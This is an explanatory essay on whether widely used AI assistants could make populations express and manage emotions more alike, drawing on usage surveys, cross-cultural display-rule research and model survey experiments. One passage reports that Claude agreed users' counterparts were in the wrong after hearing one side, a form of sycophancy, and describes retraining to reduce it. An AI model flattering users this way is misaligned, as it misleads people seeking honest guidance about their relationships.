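# Could Widely Used AI Assistants Make Populations Express and Manage Emotion More Alike?

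## What the question asks

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots or agents that run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People use them to write, look things up and get advice, including advice about feelings, such as how to answer an angry message, whether to forgive someone or how to calm down. Because a few companies supply most of these assistants, researchers have asked whether people who rely on them will come to write and reason more alike. The question here is whether whole populations could also come to show and manage their feelings in more similar ways.

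Suppose three people each had a cousin joke about their divorce in front of the whole family at a wedding. A retired teacher in Osaka would normally send a polite thank-you note that left out the joke, and let its cool tone convey her displeasure. A bus driver in Naples would phone, shout, and expect to be eating with the cousin again by Sunday. A student in Minneapolis would wait a week and then write that the joke stung. (They don't represent their countries; two families on one street can differ just as sharply.) This time, all three ask the same assistant for help with a reply, and it gives them much the same draft. The draft thanks the cousin for the wedding, says the comment hurt, allows that the cousin probably meant no harm, and offers to talk. It is a decent message, and the student sends it almost unchanged because it is close to what she would have written anyway. Using it, the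 teacher states a hurt she would have left unsaid, and the driver writes calmly instead of phoning to shout.

The shouting and the cool note are both emotional expression, the outward signs of a feeling in words, face, voice or silence. Emotion regulation is wider and covers whatever people do to change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are, or how they show them. The teacher usually regulates by suppression, which means holding back the outward signs. Had the assistant persuaded her that the joke was clumsy rather than cruel, she would have regulated by reappraisal, which changes an emotion by changing how one interprets the situation. Behind such habits stand emotion norms, a group's shared expectations about what to feel, show or do about a feeling. (Display rules, the learned norms about which emotions to show and to whom, are one kind.)

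The draft came from the assistant's default emotional style, not from the norms of any of the three families. This style is the emotions, intensity, warmth and ways of responding to distress that an assistant shows when nobody asks for anything different. Most people seem not to ask. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University polled Americans who use AI for advice, company or amusement. It found that 28% had told their chatbot how to treat and respond to them, and 16% had customized its personality.

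A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It can then write in many voices but tends toward the most common ones. In post-training, its developer adjusts it using example answers and ratings of which answers are better, and the tone that raters prefer becomes the model's default.

Developers can also change that tone later. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic made new training data by writing artificial relationship scenarios, having the model produce two answers to each, and having a second copy of Claude grade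 the answers against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. Much else changed between the two versions, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop. After the update, people who asked about a hurtful cousin were consulting a somewhat different model, though they had not requested the change.

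### Three changes that are easy to confuse

If millions of people accept drafts like the one above, the average level of expressiveness may shift, people within a group may become more alike, or different groups may become more alike. Only the last two changes are homogenization, because they reduce variation.

A small calculation keeps these apart. Put everyone on a six-point scale, from 1 for people who show almost nothing of what they feel to 6 for people who show nearly all of it. There are two groups of equal size, with means of 2 and 4. In each group the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a member and the group's mean, is 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the total variance splits into two parts that add up:

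- The variance within the groups is the standard deviation squared, which is 1.
- The variance between the groups is the average squared distance of the two group means from the overall mean of 3, or ((2 − 3)² + (4 − 3)²) / 2, which is also 1.

So the total is 2. The table shows what happens to it under several changes.

| Change | Group means | Standard deviation in each group | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
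|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone becomes more expressive | 2.5 and 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The groups move toward each other | 2.7 and 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Members of each group become more alike | 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| The groups merge while their members spread out | 3 and 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The groups move apart while their members become more alike | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

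If both means rise by half a point, people become no more alike. An experiment that found only that assistants make messages warmer would establish no more than such a rise. If the means move to 2.7 and 3.3, most of the difference between the two cultures disappears, although each still has reserved and expressive members. If the standard deviations halve instead, the gap between the means stays the same, but the unusually reserved or expressive members of each culture move closer to its average.

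The last two rows show how the total can mislead. It can stay at 2 while the difference between the groups vanishes. It can even rise while people within each group become more alike. This might happen if assistants gave each group a stereotyped version of its own manners, which would push the typical members of the two groups further apart. Tracking emotional variety therefore requires measuring differences between groups and differences within them separately.

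### The argument in five premises

The argument for expecting homogenization is modeled on work about language. Trott's *Language models and language change* lists three preconditions for language models to change how people speak and write: many people must use the models, the models' text must differ from what people would have written without them, and that text must influence its readers' later choices. Trott also distinguishes between people merely encountering more machine-written text and people changing their own default words. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a loop in which models favor common patterns, users absorb them, and the patterns become even more common. Both works deal with language, perspective or reasoning, and neither tests the idea on emotion. Applied to emotion, the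 argument needs five premises.

1. Emotion norms differ between groups, and people learn them.
2. Assistants share a default emotional style that is narrower than the range found among their users.
3. That style enters the messages people send.
4. People internalize the style, so that it persists when the assistant is absent.
5. The style spreads through a group faster than local norms restore themselves.

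Each of these can fail while the others hold. If expressiveness came mostly from inborn temperament, an assistant would have few learned norms to displace. Assistants might also differ considerably from one another, or adapt so closely to each user that styles become more varied. Trott calls the linguistic version of this outcome the nova hypothesis, a proliferation of tiny private languages, but judges that most research on text so far points toward convergence.

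The effect also depends on what people do with a draft. The bus driver might read it, laugh, and phone his cousin after all. Or he might send it and still shout at the next wedding, in which case only the family's messages have changed. If he picks up the habit of measured, written disclosure, his relatives may find it cold and tease him out of it. Groups correct their members all the time, so a new habit has to spread faster than it is corrected to become a norm.

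If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 33%. Partial outcomes still matter. If the first three premises hold but internalization doesn't occur, the messages people send one another become more uniform while they use assistants, and the old variety returns when they stop.

### How many people use assistants, and how often for feelings

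The argument requires AI assistants to be widely used, and they are. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app, a looser measure because it counts anyone who visits once in a month. These users come from many emotional cultures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that more than half of active ChatGPT users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

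Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier.

How much of this use concerns feelings depends heavily on what one counts. One measure is the share of people who use chatbots this way. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults in the same survey said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

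Other surveys give much higher numbers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026, but people could qualify by using a chatbot for entertainment. Of that group, 38% had sought advice on personal matters in the previous six months. That is about 10% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. The most relevant result for the wedding case is that 53% of the group, or about 14% of adult internet users, agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people.

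The time window affects these estimates as much as the definition does. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% of 2,028 people in the United Kingdom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. For *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. They asked whether people had used a chatbot for emotional support, which included managing stress and personal reflection. On average, 28.9% had. National figures ranged from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the United Kingdom, nearly double the AI Security Institute's figure for the same country. Of those users, 30.2% had sought support with relationships, and 44.9% said they were partly experimenting out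 of curiosity. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on survey rounds across 70 countries, reports that two-thirds of people use AI for emotional support every month. The project collects answers through an AI-enabled interface, which may attract people who already like such tools. Pew's 10% is the safer figure for American adults because its sample represents the whole adult population, including the half who never use a chatbot, but it should not be applied to other countries.

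Shares of conversations or messages are far smaller. Anthropic filtered a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users and found that about 6% of the remaining 639,000 sought personal guidance. Of those, 12% were about relationships, or roughly 0.7% of the 639,000. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that OpenAI and a Harvard economist classified 1.58 million randomly drawn ChatGPT messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play made up 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

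These small shares are compatible with the surveys. If 100 people each hold 100 conversations with an assistant, and ten of them each talk about their feelings in 20 of their conversations, then 10% of the people use the assistant this way, but only 2% of all the conversations are emotional. A small share can also be a large number of messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million.

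Topic counts probably miss much of the use that matters here. A request to soften a message to a cousin may well count as writing, which made up 24% of ChatGPT messages in the same study. About two-thirds of writing requests ask for changes to text the user supplied. The request to soften the message would not count as "expressing" in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) either, because that label is only for messages in which users voice views or feelings without wanting any information or action in return.

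The most detailed attempt to count emotional use has a similar limitation. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or shaky self-esteem, and dependence. The other twenty look for particular signs, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name, and run only when a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. The researchers described each person by the share of their conversations that a given classifier flagged.

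The main analysis in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covered more than 3 million conversations, all in English and in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of conversations contained no affective cues. The researchers also studied about 6,000 heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. On most classifiers, most of these users had conversations flagged rarely, often fewer than 1% of them. The top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few had more than half flagged.

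Voice conversations are not typical of ChatGPT use as a whole. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. Yet when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in a separate four-week trial, the assistant's side of the conversation showed more emotional cues in text. The gap on the platform may therefore reflect who chooses to speak to ChatGPT and what they talk about. The study's method suits the search for people who have grown attached to a chatbot, but a brisk request to make a note to a cousin sound kinder could fail to trigger any of the five broad classifiers.

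## How societies differ in showing and managing emotion

The first premise is that emotion norms differ between groups and that people learn them. Psychologists have studied this since the late 1960s, at first by filming people's faces and later mostly by questionnaire. Their evidence is about emotion itself rather than language, but much of it comes from university students' reports about themselves.

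### Display rules

In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen set out an idea that reconciled two camps. One camp held that people everywhere make the same faces when they feel the same things. The other pointed to the obvious differences between, say, a funeral in one country and a funeral in another. Ekman and Friesen proposed that people share the expressions but learn different display rules for using them. People learn these rules early in life, according to Matsumoto, in *Culture and Emotional Expression*. Someone who feels an emotion can show it as it is, or can do one of the following:

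- Amplify it, by showing more than they feel.
- Reduce it, by showing less than they feel.
- Neutralize it, by showing nothing.
- Qualify it, by adding a second expression that comments on the first, such as a rueful smile on top of a wince.
- Mask it, by hiding it behind a different expression.

The teacher in Osaka who thanks her cousin politely for the wedding is mostly masking.

The best-known evidence for display rules comes from an experiment that Ekman and Friesen published in 1972. Students in the United States and Japan watched neutral and stressful films while a hidden camera recorded their faces. When they watched alone, the two groups reacted in much the same way, and the frequencies of their whole-face expressions correlated at 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. With an experimenter in the room, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans. The usual explanation, which Matsumoto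 shares, is that the Japanese students had learned to mask negative feelings in front of someone of higher status.

Textbooks have relied heavily on those smiles. Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who sees facial expressions as messages to other people rather than overflow from inner feeling, interpreted them as ordinary courtesy toward the experimenter. On his account, the two groups did behave differently, but no one was necessarily hiding disgust. A later experiment counts somewhat against him. In *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression*, Matsumoto and Kupperbusch kept the basic design but grouped participants by whether they put their own goals ahead of the group's (individualistic) or the reverse (collectivistic), instead of by nationality. In front of the experimenter, the collectivistic participants masked their negative feelings, as the Japanese students seemed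 to have done, but they also masked their positive feelings, which courtesy alone would give them little reason to do. The evidence is still limited, since Matsumoto's review names hardly any other cross-cultural studies in which researchers observed people's actual expressions in more than one social setting.

Some display rules barely vary between societies. Matsumoto and a colleague analyzed photographs of judo athletes from 35 countries who fought for medals at the 2004 Olympics. No silver medalist smiled on losing the final. At the medal ceremonies about half an hour later, 54 of 56 athletes smiled, although the silver medalists' smiles were more often controlled or mixed with sadness. The researchers compared three groups (North Americans and Western Europeans, East Asians, and everyone else) and found no difference. Blind athletes at the Paralympics, some of them blind from birth,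 made almost the same expressions as the sighted ones, so people can hardly learn these expressions by watching others. Athletes presumably do learn the rule about smiling on the podium, but nearly all of them have learned the same rule, so an assistant could not make them much more alike in this respect.

To measure how these rules vary across countries, Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues introduced a questionnaire in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge* (2005). It covers five responses to an emotion: expressing, reducing, amplifying, qualifying and masking it. For *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008), many of the same researchers gave it to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Respondents everywhere endorsed more expression toward their own circle than toward outsiders. Those in individualistic countries endorsed more expression overall than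 those in collectivistic ones, but individualism and expression were only loosely related. On Matsumoto's plot of the country averages, Zimbabwe and Canada are at the top and Hong Kong is at the bottom. Italy is in the lower part, below Japan, the reverse of what the wedding example might suggest.

A single expressiveness score also doesn't capture how expression varies with who is present. Matsumoto (1990), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, asked Americans and Japanese how appropriate it was to show six emotions in various social situations. According to an open textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *cultural display rules*, the Americans found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while the Japanese found them more appropriate toward outsiders or people of lower status. Two people could therefore get the same average score even if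 one argues with family and is civil to strangers and the other does the opposite.

Display rules affect how people read emotion as well as how they show it. *Culture, Display Rules, and Emotion Judgments* reports an experiment in which American and Japanese judges saw faces showing emotions at four levels of intensity and rated how strong each display was and how strongly the person probably felt. Differences in the judges' own display rules accounted for 69% of the variance in the cultural differences between their ratings. This makes sense if people allow for local habits, since a faint frown is more noteworthy where everyone tones down their expressions. In the same way, the teacher's cool note conveys displeasure only to a cousin who knows how warm such notes usually are.

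### The feelings people want, and what those feelings do

Besides having different display rules, which govern how people show emotion, cultures differ in which feelings they encourage people to want. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls the feelings people want their ideal affect, as distinct from the feelings they actually have. Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, review research on culture and the mind and cite her finding that European Americans (white Americans, in this literature) value excitement and other energetic pleasant feelings more than East Asians do. East Asians tend to put more value on calm. Latin Americans resemble European Americans in valuing energetic feelings. Two people with different ideal affect can therefore spend an equally quiet Sunday and one will be satisfied with it while the other is disappointed.

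People in different places describe happiness differently. When researchers asked Americans and Japanese to list its features, the Americans listed almost only good things. The Japanese answers were more ambivalent, and included that happiness provokes envy in others and doesn't last. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* cites a similar contrast in public language, from a comparison of song lyrics and news articles. Positive words predominated in the Brazilian texts, while the Japanese texts had proportionally more neutral ones.

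Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues developed a different distinction, based on how emotions affect relationships. Engaging emotions connect people to others, while disengaging emotions assert their independence. Either kind can be pleasant or unpleasant.

| | Engaging | Disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Friendly feelings, closeness to others | Pride, self-esteem |
| Unpleasant | Guilt, shame | Anger, frustration |

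The best human benchmark for the question about assistants, published by Cristina Salvador and colleagues in 2024, uses this scheme. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's main study in detail because it repeats the survey with language models. In that study, 598 people from Chile, Mexico and the United States rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express the eight emotions in the table and four more general ones, such as calm and unhappy. They did this for four situations, in which something good or bad happened either to them or to someone else. All the US respondents were European Americans.

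The Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans said the opposite. But among pleasant emotions, both groups said they would express friendliness and closeness more strongly than pride and self-esteem, with a wider gap among Latin Americans. Among unpleasant emotions, both said they would express anger and frustration more strongly than guilt and shame, with a wider gap among European Americans.

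Latin Americans gave higher ratings than European Americans for expressing both engaging emotions and disengaging ones, such as pride and anger. But disengaging emotions make up a larger share of what European Americans express. A tool that nudged both groups toward the same overall intensity could leave this difference in place, and a tool that pushed everyone toward friendliness could erase it without changing how much emotion anyone expresses overall.

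Emotional expression also depended on the situation. Kitayama and Salvador report that Latin Americans' preference for expressing friendly feelings was strongest when something bad had happened to another person, while European Americans' expression of pride and similar feelings was strongest when something good had happened to themselves. Latin Americans thus seem to express emotion typically to comfort others, and European Americans to celebrate.

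Salvador's team ran a second study with about 550 people from Colombia, the United States and Japan, described in the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). The Japanese respondents expressed positive emotions less than the others but were more inclined to express guilt and shame. Japan and Colombia both have strongly interdependent cultures, in which people understand themselves mainly through their relationships, yet they differ sharply in how much warmth people show. This difference is hard to fit on a single scale from reserved and collectivistic to expressive and individualistic.

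Researchers still disagree about why Latin Americans are so expressive. Salvador's team thinks people build and keep relationships by expressing warmth. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* notes a rival view, that Latin American societies are collectivist but raise people to see themselves as independent, and that these people express emotion to show who they are. Both sides agree that the behavior differs, so the first premise holds either way. The dispute matters more for judging what people would lose if the behavior changed. *Understanding Latine Well-Being* (Espinosa and Salvador, 2026) draws on research about expressive interdependence to offer possible explanations for why people of Latin American origin live longer and happier lives than their circumstances would predict.

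Showing anger can mean different things in different societies. Kitayama and Salvador describe a comparison of students in Spain, Italy, Greece, Turkey, Cyprus, Lebanon and Egypt with students in Korea, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. In relative terms, the Mediterranean groups reported disengaging emotions, such as anger, about as intense as those of the British and American students. In the Mediterranean and Arab countries, students who felt these emotions more intensely were also more satisfied with their relationships and communities. The study found no such link in the East Asian or Western countries. In a separate experiment, Moroccan students reported stronger disengaging emotions after thinking about how they resembled their families than after thinking about how they differed from them.

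Kitayama and Salvador's tentative explanation is honor, the esteem people earn from their community partly by standing up to insults. Where honor matters, pride or anger can secure someone's place in the group. The bus driver in Naples may be doing something like this when he shouts at his cousin and expects to eat with him on Sunday. Rewriting his complaint in a measured tone would remove the anger that, in his family, might show the relationship is worth a fight. The evidence for this explanation is still early and comes from students' accounts of their feelings, not from watching families argue.

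### Managing emotion and asking for support

Showing an emotion comes fairly late in its life. James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University, arranged the ways of regulating emotion in the order in which an emotion develops. Researchers call this the process model. Its five stages, applied to the teacher in Osaka, are these:

1. Situation selection: she declines the invitation because she knows her cousin will give a speech.
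2. Situation modification: she goes, but asks a sister to steer the cousin away from the subject of the divorce.
3. Attentional deployment: she studies the flowers while he talks.
4. Cognitive change: she decides that he was nervous and misjudged the room. Reappraisal belongs here.
5. Response modulation: she is hurt, but keeps her face still and her note polite. Suppression belongs here.

The order matters because reappraisal can change a feeling before it has fully formed, while suppression begins once the feeling is present. A person who suppresses may look calm but still feel hurt. An assistant might influence several of these stages, for example by suggesting a kinder interpretation of the joke or by toning down the reply.

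Cultures differ in how much people suppress emotion and in how suppression relates to reappraisal. In 2008, Matsumoto, Yoo, Nakagawa and the Multinational Study of Cultural Display Rules research group compared the two techniques in 23 countries. Suppression was more common in countries whose cultures emphasize social order, valuing hierarchy, long-term goals and a person's place in the group. In those countries, suppression and reappraisal also tended to go together. In countries that put more value on equality and on people's freedom to pursue pleasant feelings, suppression was less common and tended to go with less reappraisal. One common explanation for the difference in suppression, repeated in *Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Contexts Associated with Emotional Outbursts*, is that people in interdependent cultures hold back to keep their relationships harmonious.

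American psychologists long regarded suppressing emotion as a bad habit, because people who do it tend to feel worse and have less satisfying relationships. Butler, Lee and Gross (2007) tested whether the social harm depends on a person's values. In their experiment, pairs of women talked after watching an upsetting film, and some were told to hide their emotions. Among women with European American values, those who suppressed became less responsive, and their partners formed worse impressions of them. These effects were weaker when the women who suppressed held more Asian values, largely because they remained more responsive. They may have had more practice at paying attention to others while hiding their own feelings.

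All of these women were in the United States, so the experiment compares people with different values inside one country and is weaker evidence about life in Tokyo or Taipei. It does suggest that whether opening up is good advice depends partly on what a person's own circle expects and on how skilled the person is at holding back. *Cultural differences in the relations between expressive flexibility and life satisfaction* examines a related skill, the ability to show more or less emotion as the situation requires. Earlier work had linked this flexibility to lower distress and better relationships, which is another reason to doubt that one level of expressiveness suits everyone.

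In a doctoral dissertation using data from 49 countries, Yeung (2025) found that among people with the same amount of negative feeling, those who expressed more of it tended to be better off. Yet life satisfaction tended to be lower in societies where people expressed a lot of negative emotion. These correlations don't show which came first, and people in unhappy societies may simply have more to complain about. Still, they are a reason not to assume that what benefits one user would also benefit a country if everybody did it.

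Cultures also differ in how people seek support from one another. Heejung Kim, David Sherman and Shelley Taylor distinguish explicit support, in which a person discloses a problem and receives advice or comfort, from implicit support, in which a person draws comfort from the company of others without disclosing the problem. They found that Asian Americans sought explicit support less than European Americans did, often because they worried about burdening others or disturbing a relationship. In related experiments, Taylor, Kim, Sherman and a colleague had people prepare for a stressful task by either writing a letter asking for support or thinking about a group they were close to. Asian Americans found the task more stressful after writing the letter, while European Americans found it more stressful after thinking about their group.

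Assistants are much better suited to support that involves talking about a problem than to support that comes from being with people without discussing it. Someone who wants an assistant's help with a family quarrel has to type out what happened, and an assistant offers no equivalent of sitting in a kitchen with an aunt who already knows and doesn't mention it.

### How people learn the norms

Expressiveness is partly inborn. Matsumoto cites research in which identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did in some of their facial reactions. But inborn temperament can't explain why the same student's face changes when an experimenter walks in. People must also learn what is expected of them, much of it without instruction. Parents name a child's feelings, respond to some tears and ignore others, and show the child how to quarrel through their own quarrels. Later, friends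 tease those who show too much emotion.

Kitayama and Salvador suggest how such lessons could become second nature. When someone shows an emotion that fits local norms, other people tend to respond well, which makes the person more likely to react the same way again. After many repetitions, the reaction becomes automatic and feels entirely sincere. If this is right, people can't easily tell which of their spontaneous feelings came from training. An assistant that responded more warmly to some ways of describing a feeling than to others would provide the same kind of feedback, though it doesn't follow that its approval matters as much as a friend's.

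Culture also helps determine what people get emotional about. Matsumoto gives the example of being cut off by another driver, which angers people who know the rules of the road and have learned to associate cars with freedom and movement. Someone from a place without cars would not get angry, and so would have no anger to suppress. By the same logic, a joke about a divorce hurts more in a family that considers divorce shameful.

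In 1979, the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild used the term "feeling rules" for norms about which emotions are appropriate to feel in a given setting. They go further than display rules, which cover only the emotions people show. Because of feeling rules, a mourner who looks sad can still be uneasy about not being sad.

Norms about emotion may be stronger in individualistic cultures, even though these cultures tell people to be themselves. In a 2023 study described by Kitayama and Salvador, Vishkin and colleagues measured how closely each person's emotional experience matched the national average and treated a close match as a sign of strong norms. The match was closer in more individualistic countries. Kitayama and Salvador suggest that people who define themselves by their inner qualities worry more about having the right ones, while collectivistic cultures put more effort into policing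 outward behavior, such as whether people stay quiet in a library. Another possible explanation is that people in rich, individualistic countries have similar emotions because they lead similar lives. Either way, the result counts against assuming that the cultures most devoted to self-expression have the most emotional variety to lose.

Children learn which feelings to want, their ideal affect, from stories as well as from people. Tsai, Louie, Chen and Uchida (2007), in *Learning What Feelings to Desire*, compared best-selling picture books from the United States and Taiwan and found that the American characters had more excited expressions. They also read children either an exciting story or a calm one. Children who heard the exciting story were more likely to choose exciting activities afterward. The effect was immediate and may have faded within hours, but it shows that a source with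 no personal relationship to a child can at least briefly shift which feelings the child wants.

Even the idea of emotional learning may carry Western assumptions. Jiménez-Balam (2024), in *Research on the socialization of emotions in Latin American indigenous communities*, argues that psychologists in this field usually treat emotions as private mental events, separate from relationships and culture. A researcher who assumes this will look for parents who talk to children about inner states, and could miss most of the teaching in a community where emotion mainly happens between people.

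### How large the differences are

The comparisons so far show that averages differ, but not how much of the variation among people lies between countries, which is the part that convergence between cultures could reduce. The clearest estimate comes from *Evidence for universality in phenomenological emotion response system coherence* (Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann, 2007), which reanalyzed an older survey of 2,921 people in 37 countries. Each person recalled occasions when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, shame and guilt, and reported how strong the feeling was, how hard they tried to control it, what they said, what their face and voice did, and how their body felt.

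Differences within countries accounted for more than 90% of the variance on every measure and more than 95% on most. In the earlier calculation, half of the variance was between the two groups, which had means of 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If their scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the more expressive group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other about 92% of the time. If only 5% of the variance were between two groups of equal size, their means would be less than half a standard deviation apart and that figure would drop to about 63%, so nationality would be a poor guide to how any one person behaves.

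Several features of the survey probably make countries look more alike than their norms are. Each respondent described a different event, so some of the variance within a country reflects the difference between, for example, a stolen bicycle and a betrayal. Careless or hurried answers add to that variance. But even if half of the variance within countries came from these two sources, removing it would raise the share between countries only from 5% to between 9% and 10%. People may also judge themselves against their neighbors. A man who would seem loud in Minneapolis can honestly call himself restrained if his family is louder, and such answers shrink the measured gap between Minneapolis and the place where he lives.

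The respondents were students, according to Turdubaeva and Lee's description of the same data in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026). Students in Lusaka and Stockholm probably have more in common than their grandmothers do. The survey asked what people had felt and done, not what they considered proper. Matsumoto and colleagues themselves think beliefs and opinions about emotion may differ more between cultures than emotional reactions do. Those beliefs matter here because users often ask an assistant what they ought to say.

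Salvador's survey also points to wide variation within each country in how strongly people said they would express a given emotion, from hardly at all to very strongly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how many of the six points on the rating scale people effectively used. The measure is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 6 if answers are spread evenly across the scale. Averaged over the emotions, it was 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in both Mexico and Chile.

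Individualism versus collectivism, researchers' favorite explanation for the differences between countries, is weaker than its popularity suggests. The best-known country scores come from Geert Hofstede's survey of IBM employees, which counted wanting enough time for oneself and one's family as individualistic and wanting training opportunities as collectivistic. Kitayama and Salvador find the logic of such items hard to see, but they defend the general dimension because two other large surveys with quite different questions produced similar rankings of countries. The scores therefore reflect a real difference between countries, though it remains unclear exactly what that difference is.

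Individualism and collectivism also leave a lot unexplained. In *The contribution of individualism vs. collectivism to cross-national differences in display rules*, Matsumoto, Takeuchi and colleagues measured them person by person in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia. Display rules still differed between the countries after they took these measurements into account. In the survey of 37 countries, long-term orientation, the degree to which a culture encourages people to put off gratification, predicted emotional reactions better than individualism did. People in collectivistic countries also did not report more intense shame or guilt, although the researchers had expected them to. Salvador's Japanese respondents did say they were more inclined to express those two emotions, but they were responding to imagined situations, while the survey asked how intensely people had felt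 the emotions in real ones.

The survey of 37 countries also suggests that reserved people are not necessarily suppressing their emotions. People in long-term-oriented cultures reported fewer words, gestures and bodily sensations, but on several measures they also reported milder feelings and less effort to control them. They may have had less to hold back. If so, an assistant that encouraged them to express suppressed feelings would be acting on a mistaken assumption.

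Research described by Maricopa Community Colleges further undermines the simple split by rating cultures on seven dimensions of the self instead of one. Western samples scored above average on five of them but below average on self-reliance and on consistency across situations. Latin American samples resembled Western ones in valuing self-expression and being different from others.

The research also covers cultures unevenly. Most of the experiments compare Americans with East Asians. *Culture Embrained* (2017) described the evidence on Latinos as mostly scant and preliminary, and Kitayama and Salvador's more recent summary table has no data on emotional expression in the Arab world or South Asia. National borders are also a crude substitute for cultures. Matsumoto's later work found that display rules differ among ethnic groups within the United States, and a national average hides those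 differences.

These doubts weaken claims about particular countries much more than the first premise. Norms for showing and managing emotion do differ between groups, and people do learn them. But most of the variety is probably inside countries, between families and between individuals. If differences between countries account for about 5% of the total variance, making every national average identical would remove only that 5%. Halving the standard deviation within every country, as in the earlier table, would remove about 71%.

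A shared influence also does not necessarily make countries more alike. According to Kitayama and Salvador, values have shifted toward individualism in most countries in recent decades, but because the shift has been so widespread, the relative differences between cultures have stayed about the same.

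## The default emotional style of assistants, and how alike they are

The second premise is that assistants share a default emotional style that is narrower than the range of styles among their users. Comparing assistants with one another can show that they are alike, but showing that their style is narrower requires comparing them with people. The most detailed such comparison on emotion uses a questionnaire. Other studies measure the emotional tone of models' ordinary replies but do not compare them with human replies. A larger body of research examines the meaning of replies but not their tone.

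### Models answering a survey about emotion

Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the questions from Cristina Salvador's survey to six language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small GPT model. In each prompt, they told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a white American citizen living in the United States, and gave it one of the survey's four situations, such as doing badly on a test. They then asked it to rate how strongly it would express one emotion, by gesture or facial expression, while discussing the situation with friends and family.

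The researchers gave each persona 48 prompts, covering twelve emotions in four situations. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. They ran each prompt 190 times to compare the spread of ratings with the spread among people. They prompted the Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish, as in the human survey, and collected 164,160 ratings in total.

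All six models favored engaging emotions for both groups, although European Americans in the human survey had favored disengaging ones. The models were right about Latin Americans, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they gave the same answer for both groups. Every model except Qwen even portrayed the white American as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than the Mexican and the Chilean did.

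| Comparison | People | The six models |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging or disengaging emotions, Latin Americans | Engaging stronger | All agree |
| Engaging or disengaging emotions, European Americans | Disengaging stronger | All reversed |
| Gap between friendly feelings and pride | Larger for Latin Americans | Five reversed; DeepSeek shows no clear difference |
| Anger and frustration or guilt and shame | Anger and frustration stronger | Five agree; Mistral reversed |
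| Overall expressiveness | Latin Americans higher | Mistral and Qwen agree; Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi reversed; GPT shows no clear difference |
| Positive or negative emotions | Positive stronger | All agree |

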